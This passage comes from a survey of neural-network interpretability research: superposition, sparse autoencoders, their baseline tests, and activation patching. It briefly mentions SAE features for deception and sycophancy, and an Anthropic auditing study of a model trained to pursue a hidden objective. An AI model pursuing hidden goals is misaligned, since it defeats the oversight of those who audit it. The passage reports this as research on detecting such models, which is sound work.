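The network could instead give two features a dimension each and always output p for the third, with an expected error of p(1 − p). If features are active 10% of the time, the triangle's error is about 0.017 and the alternative's is 0.09. If they are active half the time, the triangle's error is 0.56 and the alternative's is 0.25. The two errors are equal at p = 1/3.

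The ReLU also matters, because without it the readouts of −0.5 would be errors even with one active feature. A purely linear network never gains from representing more features than it has dimensions, and learns only the most important ones. With a ReLU, the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained represented more features as the features became rarer. Given five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, a network represented only the two most important when the features were always active. At 80% sparsity it represented four, as two pairs of opposite vectors, and at 90% it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon.

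Elhage and colleagues thought superposition probably occurs in real networks, but were much less sure that the geometric patterns do. As indirect evidence of superposition, they noted that InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, which detect more complex and presumably rarer things. Theorists still use their model. For example, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes partial superposition, in which the network drops some features, from full superposition, in which it represents them all.

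### Is entanglement the same problem?

A layer can be entangled without superposition. Suppose two neurons represent two features along the diagonals (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, so the code is entangled and the neurons are polysemantic. But the directions are at right angles, so a linear readout recovers both features perfectly even when they are active together. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each feature its own neuron. No rotation can do this for the triangle, because it has three features and two axes.

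| Code | Some neuron depends on several features | Nonlinear mixing | More features than dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, one neuron each | no | no | no |
| Two features on the diagonals of two neurons | yes | no | no |
| Three features 120 degrees apart in two neurons | yes | no | yes |
| Two features with a neuron each, plus a neuron for "both" | yes | yes | no |

By the strict definition, superposition always involves entanglement, but entanglement can occur without it. Casper was right that the two fields overlap, but their researchers mostly worked on different parts of the problem. Disentanglement researchers usually looked for a few important factors, such as an object's position and color, and tried to give each its own axis. Elhage and colleagues studied large numbers of features that each matter only occasionally. They suggested that superposition might be one reason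 disentangling is so difficult.

The word-sense paper is mathematically closer to the toy model, since both write a vector as a weighted sum of directions. But a word's embedding contains all its senses in fixed proportions, whichever sense a sentence uses. In the toy model, the weights change with each input, and the benefit of superposition depends on most of them being zero.

### What the older literature could have taught

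*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer et al., 2018) proved that no method can reliably disentangle arbitrary data from unlabeled examples alone. For any set of independent factors with a joint probability density, there are infinitely many ways to mix them so that every new factor depends on every old one, yet the new factors have the same distribution as the old. For example, if z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normal variables, so are (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. An image generator could produce the same collection of images from either pair, so no one can tell from the images alone which pair is the true one.

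They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of simple images whose true factors they knew. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and settings together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed, which determines things like a network's starting weights. Settings that had scored well did at least as well as randomly chosen ones 81% of the time on the same data and measure, but only 55% of the time on different data with a different measure. They found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

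The theorem doesn't rule out recovering features from superposition. It covers arbitrary data, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that real data may have structure that favors the right answer. Researchers who study superposition assume such structure: features combine linearly and are rarely active. Linearity alone can make a big difference. Locatello and colleagues cite a 1994 result that independent signals can be recovered from linear mixtures if the signals don't follow a bell curve.

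But those assumptions might be wrong for a given network, and a method that relies on them will still return a set of directions. Researchers who knew these results had good reason to state their assumptions, repeat the analysis with several random seeds and test it first on data with known features. The same precautions apply to sparse autoencoders, which safety researchers later adopted to find features in superposition.

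### The argument over new names

Casper thought the new vocabulary had isolated researchers who were working on the same problem and led to confusion and redundant work. "Entanglement" was the more established term when Olah's group introduced its own. Casper accepted that the group knew of the disentanglement literature and that the 2022 paper discussed it much more thoroughly, but he thought the 2017 and 2020 articles should have engaged with it more.

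Personal connections support him on the first point and show that Olah and colleagues did not unknowingly rediscover disentanglement. They thanked Aaron Courville, a founder of disentanglement research, for his comments on *Zoom In*, and Olah had presented its ideas at Mila, the institute that Bengio founded. Roger Grosse, an author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, had helped develop one of the six methods that Locatello tested.

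The group may have been less familiar with some of the other work. The 2022 paper cites Thorpe and Bengio, but not Arora, Locatello or any paper on mixed selectivity. Elhage and colleagues wrote that they knew of two separate origins of the idea of superposition in neural networks: the study of polysemantic neurons and a 2019 paper on storing several models in one set of weights. Arora's paper on word senses had already used "superposition" for a similar idea, so the group probably either didn't know of it or didn't see the connection.

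A commenter on Casper's post doubted that it was necessarily bad for two groups to work on the same idea under different names. Casper replied that the difference in terms had confused and limited him personally, and that disentanglement researchers had developed useful ways to make networks more interpretable by design, while safety researchers had not. The commenter answered that groups within a research community often use different terms, that restating, renaming and even reinventing ideas can help a field progress, and that two papers on the same topic rarely do the same thing technically. The commenter still wanted to see a specific harm, such as a paper that presented an already published result as new, or a concrete case of confusion that better terminology would have prevented.

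The original post did make one specific complaint. Researchers at Anthropic had proposed an activation function that makes neurons in a layer compete, in the hope that each would have fewer meanings. Casper pointed out that competition between neurons was an old idea, which AlexNet had used in 2012, and that the Anthropic paper barely discussed such precedents. This is a fair criticism of how the paper gave credit, but it doesn't show that anyone wasted their time. Locatello's negative results would have been a stronger example, but Casper cited that paper only for its description of the field's goals. None of the earlier work he listed shows how sparsity determines whether superposition is worthwhile, which is the toy model's main result.

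In a 2025 post, *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Lee Sharkey argued that polysemantic neurons puzzled interpretability researchers only because they had overlooked neuroscience, where mixed selectivity may have been observed as early as 1998. He also suggested that Bruno Olshausen and David Field had described superposition as a strategy for the brain by 1997. Mixed selectivity is a weak precedent, since it mainly describes single neurons and the usual explanation for it involves adding dimensions. Olshausen and Field's work is a much better one, because their sparse coding represents an image with a few directions from a set larger than the number of dimensions. When a reader asked what difference this history should make, Sharkey replied that knowing more neuroscience might have saved interpretability researchers some time, but not "a huge amount of time".

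## Dictionary learning, from sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

If a layer holds features in superposition, labeling its neurons one at a time won't reveal them, so researchers need to find the directions that represent them. *Dictionary learning* does this without labeled data. It looks for a large set of directions, the dictionary, such that a sum of just a few of them approximates any activation vector. Neuroscientists applied it to images in the 1990s, and NLP researchers applied it to word vectors in the 2010s. AI safety researchers took it up in 2022, and within two years it was their best-known method for decomposing language models.

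### Reconstruction and sparsity

Let x be an activation vector, and let D be a matrix whose columns are the directions in the dictionary. The aim is to write

x = Da + e

where a is a list of coefficients, one per direction and nearly all zero, and e is a small error. D usually has more columns than x has entries, so many different choices of a fit equally well. To choose among them, dictionary learning minimizes

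‖x − Da‖² + λ Σ|aᵢ|

over a large set of examples, with one D for the whole set and a separate a for each example. The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and its approximation. The second, called the L1 penalty, adds up the sizes of the coefficients, and λ sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy.

The toy model's three directions, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), add up to zero, so different coefficients can produce the same x. If only the second feature is active, with a value of 2, then x = (−1, 1.74). The coefficients (0, 2, 0) and (1, 3, 1) both reproduce x exactly. The penalty favors (0, 2, 0), the sparse answer, because its coefficients sum to 2 instead of 5.

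The penalty also has two unwanted effects. It shrinks the coefficients that should be nonzero. For example, if the true value is 2 and λ = 1, the loss (2 − a)² + a is lowest at a = 1.5. Training can also lower the penalty without setting more coefficients to zero, because doubling every direction and halving every coefficient gives the same reconstruction for half the penalty. Researchers prevent this by limiting the length of the directions.

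Classical sparse coding runs a search to find the coefficients for each new x. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) learns to compute them in one step. Its encoder is a layer of ordinary neurons,

a = ReLU(Ex + b)

and its decoder multiplies the result by D. If the rows of E are the same three directions and b is zero, the encoder's sums for x = (−1, 1.74) are about −1, 2 and −1, and the ReLU turns them into (0, 2, 0). Training adjusts E, b and D together to minimize the same loss.

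### From photographs to word vectors

In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied sparse coding to small patches of nature photographs, so x was a list of pixel values. They tried several sparsity penalties, including the sum of absolute values. Most of the directions they learned were short edges, each at its own position and angle, much like the patterns that activate neurons in the brain's primary visual cortex. Principal component analysis of the same kind of patch gives patterns that cover the whole patch. Olshausen and Field had not built edges into the algorithm, and they took the similarity to the visual cortex as a sign that the cortex may use a sparse code.

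NLP researchers wanted sparse codes because they couldn't interpret the individual entries of word vectors. In 2012 Brian Murphy and colleagues learned sparse, non-negative vectors directly from counts of which words occur together. In 2015 Manaal Faruqui and colleagues started from already trained word vectors and learned a larger dictionary for them. They added a penalty on the squared size of the dictionary to the loss above, which stops the codes from shrinking toward zero while the dictionary grows to compensate. Arora's group similarly used sparse coding to separate the senses of words.

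Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, replaced the search with a sparse autoencoder. It turned 300-dimensional vectors for 15,000 common words into vectors with 1,000 entries between 0 and 1. To test the result, they showed crowd workers five words for each of 300 randomly chosen dimensions, the four with the highest values and one "intruder" with a low value, and asked them to pick out the intruder. Three workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

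| Word vectors | Starting from GloVe | Starting from word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 26% |
| Faruqui's sparse coding | 28% | 42% |
| SPINE | 68% | 75% |

People could hardly do better than chance with the original dimensions, while most of SPINE's dimensions had a recognizable theme. For "remote", the most active dimensions included one for villages and huts and another for buttons and passwords. Performance dropped little on most tasks that used the vectors, such as classifying news articles, although the new vectors were worse at predicting how similar people judge two words to be. With 2,000 or more dimensions, the themes became even clearer, but performance on those tasks fell sharply.

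Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning*, used classical sparse coding to analyze word vectors. They split the vector for "apple" into factors for technology, fruit, dessert and living things. They also tested the factors by adding them to other word vectors. The vector for "king" plus four times the "female" factor was nearest to "queen", and "hospital" plus four times the "vehicle" factor was nearest to "ambulance". Just under 10% of the factors had no meaning that they could identify.

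### One dictionary for all of BERT

Unlike a word vector, which is the same in every sentence, the vector a transformer computes for a word depends on its context. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, extended the method to these contextual vectors. Each layer of BERT adds its output to that of earlier layers, so they expected the same directions to appear in many layers and learned a single dictionary for all the layers. This let them plot how strongly each direction, which they called a transformer factor, was active in each layer.

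One factor responded to the word "left". In the embedding layer, it was equally active for every sense of the word. By layer 2 it was more active when "left" was a verb, as in "he left the building", and by layer 4 its activation alone nearly separated the verb from the other uses. A classifier using only this activation identified the verb with an F1 score of 96.5 (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of verbs detected). A version of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech scored 96.3, and an older tagger scored 94.1.

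A lead of 0.2 points on one word means little, and the comparison favors the factor because the two taggers have to handle every word, while the classifier only had to handle "left". The result is still striking because the method used no grammatical labels to find the direction. Other factors, mostly in later layers, responded to whole patterns, such as a string of adjectives or a measurement followed by its conversion, as in "56 inches (140 cm)".

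Yun and colleagues argued that probes can only check for structure a researcher already has in mind, while a dictionary may reveal something unexpected. Safety researchers later gave the same reason for using SAEs.

### Sparse autoencoders in safety research

*Toy Models of Superposition* suggested dictionary learning as one way to recover features from superposition. Three months later, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) tried the simplest version in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They made artificial activations by adding up a few directions from a known set twice as large as the number of dimensions, then trained an SAE on them. The SAE reconstructed the data and also recovered the original directions, which slightly surprised them. This worked for values of λ that varied almost tenfold and for dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary. Their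 results on a small language model were much less clear.

Two groups applied SAEs to language models at about the same time. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied them to two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They labeled and scored the SAE's features with OpenAI's method for neurons, then compared the scores with those for neurons, random directions and directions found by two older methods. The SAE's features scored much higher in the early layers of Pythia-70M, but barely higher in its last layer. The reconstruction also lost information. Replacing the activations in layer 2 with the SAE's version raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40, roughly equivalent to going from 25 to 40 equally likely options for each token.

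*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. The team had first tried to prevent superposition by training models whose neurons rarely fire together. This didn't make the neurons interpretable, and a small example shows why. Suppose four equally common features each predict a different next token, and the model has only one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires for one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly but can only assign equal probability to the other three, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it fires for two features, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favors a neuron that fires for two features, even without superposition.

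They also tried classical dictionary learning, but worried that it might be powerful enough to find information that the network itself can't extract. In the toy model, when the first two features are both 1, the network can output only 0.5 for each, but a search for non-negative coefficients would recover values close to 1 for both. An SAE is less likely to do this because its encoder resembles a layer of the network. Training an SAE also takes little enough compute to be practical on the 8 billion activation vectors they used.

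They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features and found that larger dictionaries split features into more specific ones. With 512 features, a single feature responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096, three did. One responded more to letters and another more to digits. The third, which at first seemed to follow no rule, responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text. Nobody had thought to look for this feature, so no probe would have found it. But the splitting makes it doubtful that a layer has one correct number of features. Cunningham and colleagues had a similar doubt, because accuracy fell smoothly as they increased sparsity and no setting stood out as the right one.

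In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use. They found features for deception, sycophancy and dangerous code, and changed the model's behavior by *clamping* a feature, which means fixing its coefficient at a chosen value c. If the feature has direction d and its coefficient would otherwise be aᵢ, the new activation is

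x + (c − aᵢ)d

Clamping a feature is ordinary steering, except that the amount added depends on how active the feature already is. When "Scaling Monosemanticity" clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

### How much of the earlier work they knew

Safety researchers acknowledged that others had invented dictionary learning. Sharkey and colleagues credited sparse coding to Olshausen and Field's 1996 paper and to work in signal processing. They cited no research on word vectors and didn't mention Yun's dictionary for BERT. They seem to have come to the method through neuroscience and mathematics rather than NLP.

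Cunningham and colleagues cite Yun's paper in their introduction as a similar approach, and name it again as one of a limited number of earlier attempts to learn sparse dictionaries for trained models. They do not cite Faruqui, Arora, SPINE or Zhang, though Yun's introduction cites all of these except SPINE. When the team announced the paper online, a reader asked whether they had searched the wider academic literature, and listed several papers on making networks sparse. One of the team replied that he had searched a fair amount, but narrowly, for sparse coding and ways to decompose activations, and had found little beyond Yun's work. He admitted that the list showed a big gap in his knowledge and promised to add more background. The paper now cites at least three of the reader's suggestions. Neither he nor the reader mentioned the work on word vectors, which was closer to the paper's method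 than anything on the list.

This exchange is unusually good evidence because it shows what a researcher had looked for as well as what he cited. His search failed partly because he was looking for work on language models, and the earlier papers concerned word embeddings. The papers were also harder to find because they used different names for the directions. Arora used "discourse atoms", Zhang used "word factors" and Yun used "transformer factors".

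About two weeks later, Bricken and colleagues filled most of the gap by crediting Faruqui, Arora, SPINE, Zhang and Yun, along with Sharkey's report. They described their work as part of a longer tradition and said that writing activations as a sparse sum of directions was not new.

The researchers also had more contact with each other than their citations show. Olshausen was a coauthor of both Zhang's and Yun's papers, and Olah's group had thanked him in *Zoom In*. The acknowledgments in Sharkey's report name Trenton Bricken, who later led the SAE work at Anthropic. SAEs are therefore an acknowledged revival, though some of the researchers learned of the language research only after they had chosen the method.

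### Old trouble with the L1 penalty

SPINE tried the L1 penalty in 2017 and abandoned it. Getting dimensions with clear themes required a very large penalty weight, λ, which ruined the reconstruction. The paper explains that the penalty pushes every value towards zero, including those that should be high. The penalty also ignores how activations are distributed across dimensions. If each word activates one of two dimensions, the total penalty is the same whether half the words activate each dimension or all of them activate the second and leave the first unused. The paper reports signs of such unused dimensions in its experiments.

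Safety researchers ran into both problems. In a later review of the 2022 report, its lead author wrote that the L1 penalty probably makes SAEs systematically underestimate the coefficients, and a reader worked out the example in which a true value of 2 becomes 1.5. SAEs also had unused dimensions, called *dead features*, which never activate. In one of Cunningham's dictionaries, which had twice as many features as the layer had neurons, fewer than half the features were active enough to label. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead features to match activations that the SAE reconstructed badly. Even so, about 65% of the features in Templeton's largest dictionary were dead.

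SPINE's remedies included a penalty on any dimension whose average value over all words exceeded 0.15, which spread activity across more dimensions. Another penalty, z(1 − z), was largest when a value z was 0.5 and vanished at 0 and 1, so it pushed values towards 0 or 1. Knowing this might have warned safety researchers about the L1 penalty, but they couldn't have simply copied the solution, because a feature's strength carries information in a language model and forcing it towards 0 or 1 would destroy much of that information.

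The fixes they adopted came from elsewhere. In 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI dropped the L1 penalty and kept only the k largest coefficients for each input. They credited this design to 2013 work by Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey, which SPINE's developers had also built on. Google DeepMind's JumpReLU SAEs penalize the number of active features instead of their size, so the penalty doesn't shrink the features that are active.

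Instability has been harder to fix. Dictionary learning has many local optima, so runs that start from different random values can end with different dictionaries. Sharkey and colleagues hoped to use similarity between dictionaries as a sign that they had found the true features. On artificial data, dictionaries of different sizes matched when the settings were right, but on the language model they often differed substantially. Sharkey later suspected that those SAEs had not been trained for long enough.

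Longer training hasn't removed the problem. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs with 131,000 features on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that just 30% of the features were shared. Bricken and colleagues had more encouraging results when they compared dictionaries for two separately trained one-layer models. The median correlation between a feature and its closest match in the other model was 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons. So SAE features can be more reproducible than neurons but still too unstable to treat as a complete list of what a model represents.

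### Matrix factorization and SAEs in vision

Vision researchers were using *non-negative matrix factorization*, a close relative of dictionary learning, well before SAEs became popular. It also writes each activation vector as Da, but requires every entry of D and a to be zero or more, and usually has fewer directions than neurons. In 2018 Olah and colleagues used it in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* to reduce hundreds of neurons in InceptionV1 to a few groups that a person could take in at once. Olah, a founder of the mechanistic interpretability community, had therefore factorized activations four years before the toy model of superposition.

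In 2023, Thomas Fel and colleagues presented CRAFT, which combines factorization with other steps to explain a classifier more fully. It cuts the images of a class into small crops, factorizes their activations, and shows the crops in which each direction is strongest. If a direction seems to mix several concepts, the method returns to an earlier layer to split it. It then varies the coefficients and measures how much the class score changes to find which concepts affect the classifier's output.

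Later that year Fel's group showed that several ways of extracting concepts from image networks are dictionary learning with different restrictions. K-means clustering allows only one nonzero coefficient, equal to 1. Principal component analysis requires the directions to be at right angles, and non-negative factorization allows no negative numbers. The paper came out a few months before the two SAE papers on language models. Cunningham's references don't include it or CRAFT, and Bricken's account of earlier dictionary learning covers only language.

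In 2024 researchers brought the method back from language to vision. Liv Gorton trained SAEs on InceptionV1, the network studied in the Circuits thread, and found curve detectors that the thread's researchers had missed because they looked at single neurons. Others trained SAEs on vision transformers and image generators, and *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) used SAEs to collect 6,600 features from all layers of a model.

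In 2025, Fel and colleagues addressed the instability problem with *Archetypal SAE*, which requires each direction in the dictionary to be a weighted average of real activations. This constraint limits how much the dictionary can vary between runs. They borrowed the idea from a 1994 statistical method, so the vision researchers were also reviving older work.

### Tests against simple baselines

Until 2025, researchers mostly judged SAEs by how well they reconstructed activations and how sensible their features looked. An SAE can do well on both measures without being useful, and can produce plausible features even from a network with random weights. In 2025, three groups compared SAEs with much simpler methods on practical tasks.

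In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods on two tasks with Google's Gemma 2 models. The first task was to detect whether a text contained a given concept, scored by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it (0.5 is chance). The second was to steer the model to work the concept into its answers. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, for fluency and for following the instruction, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. The 500 concepts for each setting came from the labels of Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs.

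| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

LoRA is a lightweight form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weights. The difference-in-means vector, which takes a few lines of code and 144 labeled examples, beat the SAEs on both tasks. But the last two rows show that poor labels caused most of the SAEs' trouble with detection. When Wu and colleagues chose a feature using the labeled examples instead of the feature's own label, the detection score rose to 0.917. Word counts did about as well, so many of the concepts must have been easy to spot from vocabulary alone. Choosing a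 better feature for detection didn't improve steering.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs under more favorable conditions. They used 113 datasets, with tasks from recognizing front-page headlines to judging whether a sentence is grammatical. They compared probes trained on a model's raw activations with probes trained on the 16 or 128 SAE features that differed most between each task's two classes. If SAE features match real concepts, they should help most when data are poor, so the researchers also tried small training sets, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data unlike the training data.

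In most of these tests, they measured what a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available. For each dataset, they used validation data to pick the best method, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and compared the two choices on new data. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAEs gave no meaningful improvement in the harder conditions either. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

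The same study shows how a weak baseline can mislead. In a direct comparison, SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When Kantamneni and colleagues used every token for the SAE probes, the share rose to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once they did the same for the ordinary probes. SAE features also helped them notice that many sentences in a standard grammar dataset had the wrong label and that the AI-written texts in another dataset usually ended in a period, but ordinary logistic regression revealed both as well.

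Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result when they tried to detect users' harmful intent in test prompts that differed from the training prompts. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which needed little compute and worked very well, and the team decided to put less effort into basic research on SAEs. Two of its members, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, had helped build Gemma Scope's SAEs and also worked on Kantamneni's project.

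The tests were limited because each began with a concept that the researchers could name and had labeled examples for, which is where an unsupervised method has the least to offer. Kantamneni and colleagues called their study a single data point and noted that even a perfect list of a model's features might improve probes only slightly. They also argued in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness. They had compared eight SAE designs, from the original to the latest, and found no statistically significant improvement in probing, which supports this argument.

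### SAEs since the baseline tests

Defenders of SAEs have mainly argued that the tests used the wrong features. In 2025 Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov pointed out that a feature that responds to a concept in the input may have little effect on the output. They proposed an "output score" to find features that do affect it, and reported that steering with SAEs worked two to three times better once they discarded features with low scores. The work improved a method from safety research, a field Belinkov had criticized in 2023 for ignoring NLP research.

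Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also replaced the features' labels. They ran Gemma 2 9B on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched SAE features to the tags, kept the 50 best matches for each site, and steered with them using AxBench's instructions and scoring. On several sites, the SAEs scored about as high as AxBench's figure for LoRA but lower than prompting. Randomly chosen features with their standard labels did about as badly as Wu's group had found, so the improvement came from how the features were chosen and labeled. Leaving out the output score lowered the results only modestly.

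Their study doesn't overturn AxBench, because they set an easier test. Wu's group tested each method on every concept in a list, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen started from the features that best matched a tag. Their tags were also simpler than AxBench's concepts, which raised the scores for prompting as well. The results show that some SAE features steer well, but not that an SAE will have a good feature for any concept a user needs. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to a model, more useful for checking what a feature means than for running a product.

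By 2026 few researchers would choose an SAE to detect or steer a concept for which they already had examples. The better reason to use one is still to find features nobody knew to look for, such as the base64 feature. For this use, too, SAEs need to be compared with simpler methods. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what it was. Three succeeded, using techniques that included SAEs, but searching text by meaning was also a good way to find clues.

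## Causal interventions on a network's internals

A network's activations can contain information that has no effect on its output. Suppose one neuron in a layer responds to French text and another to angry text, and the next layer multiplies the first by 0 and the second by 3. A probe could identify French text perfectly from this layer, and the label "French" would fit the first neuron just as well, but that neuron doesn't affect the output. To find out what information a network uses, researchers have to change an activation and see whether the output changes. By 2018, both vision and NLP researchers were doing this.

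### Switching neurons off

The simplest intervention is *ablation*, which fixes a neuron's activation at a constant, usually zero, on every input. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used it to test whether the neurons that are easiest to label also matter most. They gave each neuron a class selectivity score,

(μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

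where μ₁ is its mean activation on its favorite class and μ₂ its mean on all the others. A neuron that averages 9 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.8. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, selectivity had almost no relation to the damage from ablating a neuron (a rank correlation of 0.095). In a network trained on small photographs the correlation was −0.43, so the selective neurons tended to matter less.

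This raised doubts about the value of Network Dissection, which had counted neurons that detect recognizable things. Three months later, some of its developers responded in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018). The paper confirmed that ablating one neuron barely changes overall accuracy, but reported large effects on particular classes. Removing a neuron for beds from a network that recognizes 365 kinds of scene lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Overall accuracy barely reflects such losses because a 23-point drop on one class in 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Removing the five most important neurons for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, while removing random neurons had almost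 no effect.

Ablation can still mislead if several neurons have the same function, because the others make up for the missing one. It also can't show whether a network had to learn selective neurons. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) tested this by penalizing selectivity during training. According to the summary in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), networks don't need selective neurons, and learning them sometimes makes a network worse. This is compatible with the bedroom result, since a trained network may rely on a neuron that it didn't need to learn.

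### Correcting a language model in mid-sentence

In NLP, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) made a more targeted change to a recurrent network in *Under the Hood*. The network sometimes predicted the wrong verb form when other nouns stood between the subject and the verb. In the sentences it got wrong, its activations had often, from the start, poorly encoded whether the subject was singular or plural. So they paused the network just after the subject, used a classifier to nudge the activations towards the correct number, and then ran it on the rest of the sentence.

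Before the intervention, the network gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests" in "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests". Afterward, it gave "suggests" a clearly higher probability. The share of correct verbs rose from 78.1% to 85.4% over the whole test, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on grammatical nonsense sentences. The researchers had to supply the right answer, so the method can't be used to improve a working model. But the result is good evidence that the network used the information the classifier had found, because if the classifier had picked up an irrelevant correlation, the intervention probably wouldn't have changed the verbs.

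### How activation patching works

Ablation shows that a component matters but reveals little about what information it carries. *Activation patching* helps identify that information by using two inputs that differ in one respect. For example, a good language model continues the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right continuation. Researchers usually call the first prompt clean and the second corrupted.

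1. Run the clean prompt and save all the activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record *m*, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the output of one attention head at one position with its saved value from the clean run. Let the later layers compute as usual, and record the new *m*.

The head's effect is the share of the difference between the two prompts that the patch restores:

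(m patched − m corrupted) / (m clean − m corrupted)

Suppose *m* is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. If patching one head raises *m* from −3 to 0, its effect is 3/6, or 0.5. If patching another raises *m* to −2.9, its effect is about 0.02. The prompts differ only in which name is repeated, so the first head must carry something that depends on which name that is. It could also have many other functions that this pair of prompts would not reveal.

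Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, to see whether the model needs the head. The two tests can give different results. If two heads can each produce the right answer alone, restoring either one is enough to recover it, but corrupting only one leaves the answer unchanged.

### Where patching came from

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied a method from causal statistics to language models. Mediation analysis separates a cause's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables between a model's input and its output.

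After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, so the ratio of "he" to "she" was 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. A neuron's *indirect effect* is how much the ratio changes when the prompt keeps "nurse" but the neuron is given the value it would have had with "man". This intervention is activation patching. The *direct effect* is how much the ratio changes when "man" replaces "nurse" but the neuron is held at its old value. In a similar test on pronouns, patching 10 of the 144 attention heads in the smallest standard GPT-2 had as much effect as patching all of them.

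In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) used swaps to test whether BERT follows a particular algorithm for deciding whether one sentence implies another. "Holding flowers" implies "holding plants", but "not" reverses the direction, so "not holding plants" implies "not holding flowers". The algorithm compares the two nouns, stores which is more general, and reverses the result if the sentences contain "not".

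The answer to both examples above is "implies". Suppose BERT follows the algorithm and stores the noun comparison in a certain activation. If a researcher copies that activation from the flowers-to-plants example into the one with "not", BERT should reverse the copied comparison and answer "doesn't imply", which is wrong for both examples. Geiger and colleagues call this swap an *interchange intervention*. BERT behaved as predicted on large subsets of the data, but not all of it. A probe had also found the noun comparison in BERT, but Geiger and colleagues noted that probes alone can't show whether a model uses the information they find.

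Two well-known studies from 2022 brought these methods to safety researchers. In the ROME paper, Kevin Meng, David Bau, Alex Andonian and Yonatan Belinkov used a variant called *causal tracing* to find where GPT models recall facts. They added random noise to the embedding of a subject such as "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer answered "Seattle", and then restored one activation at a time. Restoring middle-layer activations at the subject's last token did the most to recover the correct answer. Later that year, Kevin Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, explained how GPT-2 completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. They identified 26 attention heads involved in the task. Some detect the repeated name, others stop the model from attending to it, and others copy the remaining name. When the researchers ablated the main copying heads, backup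 heads took over, much as redundant neurons can in image networks.

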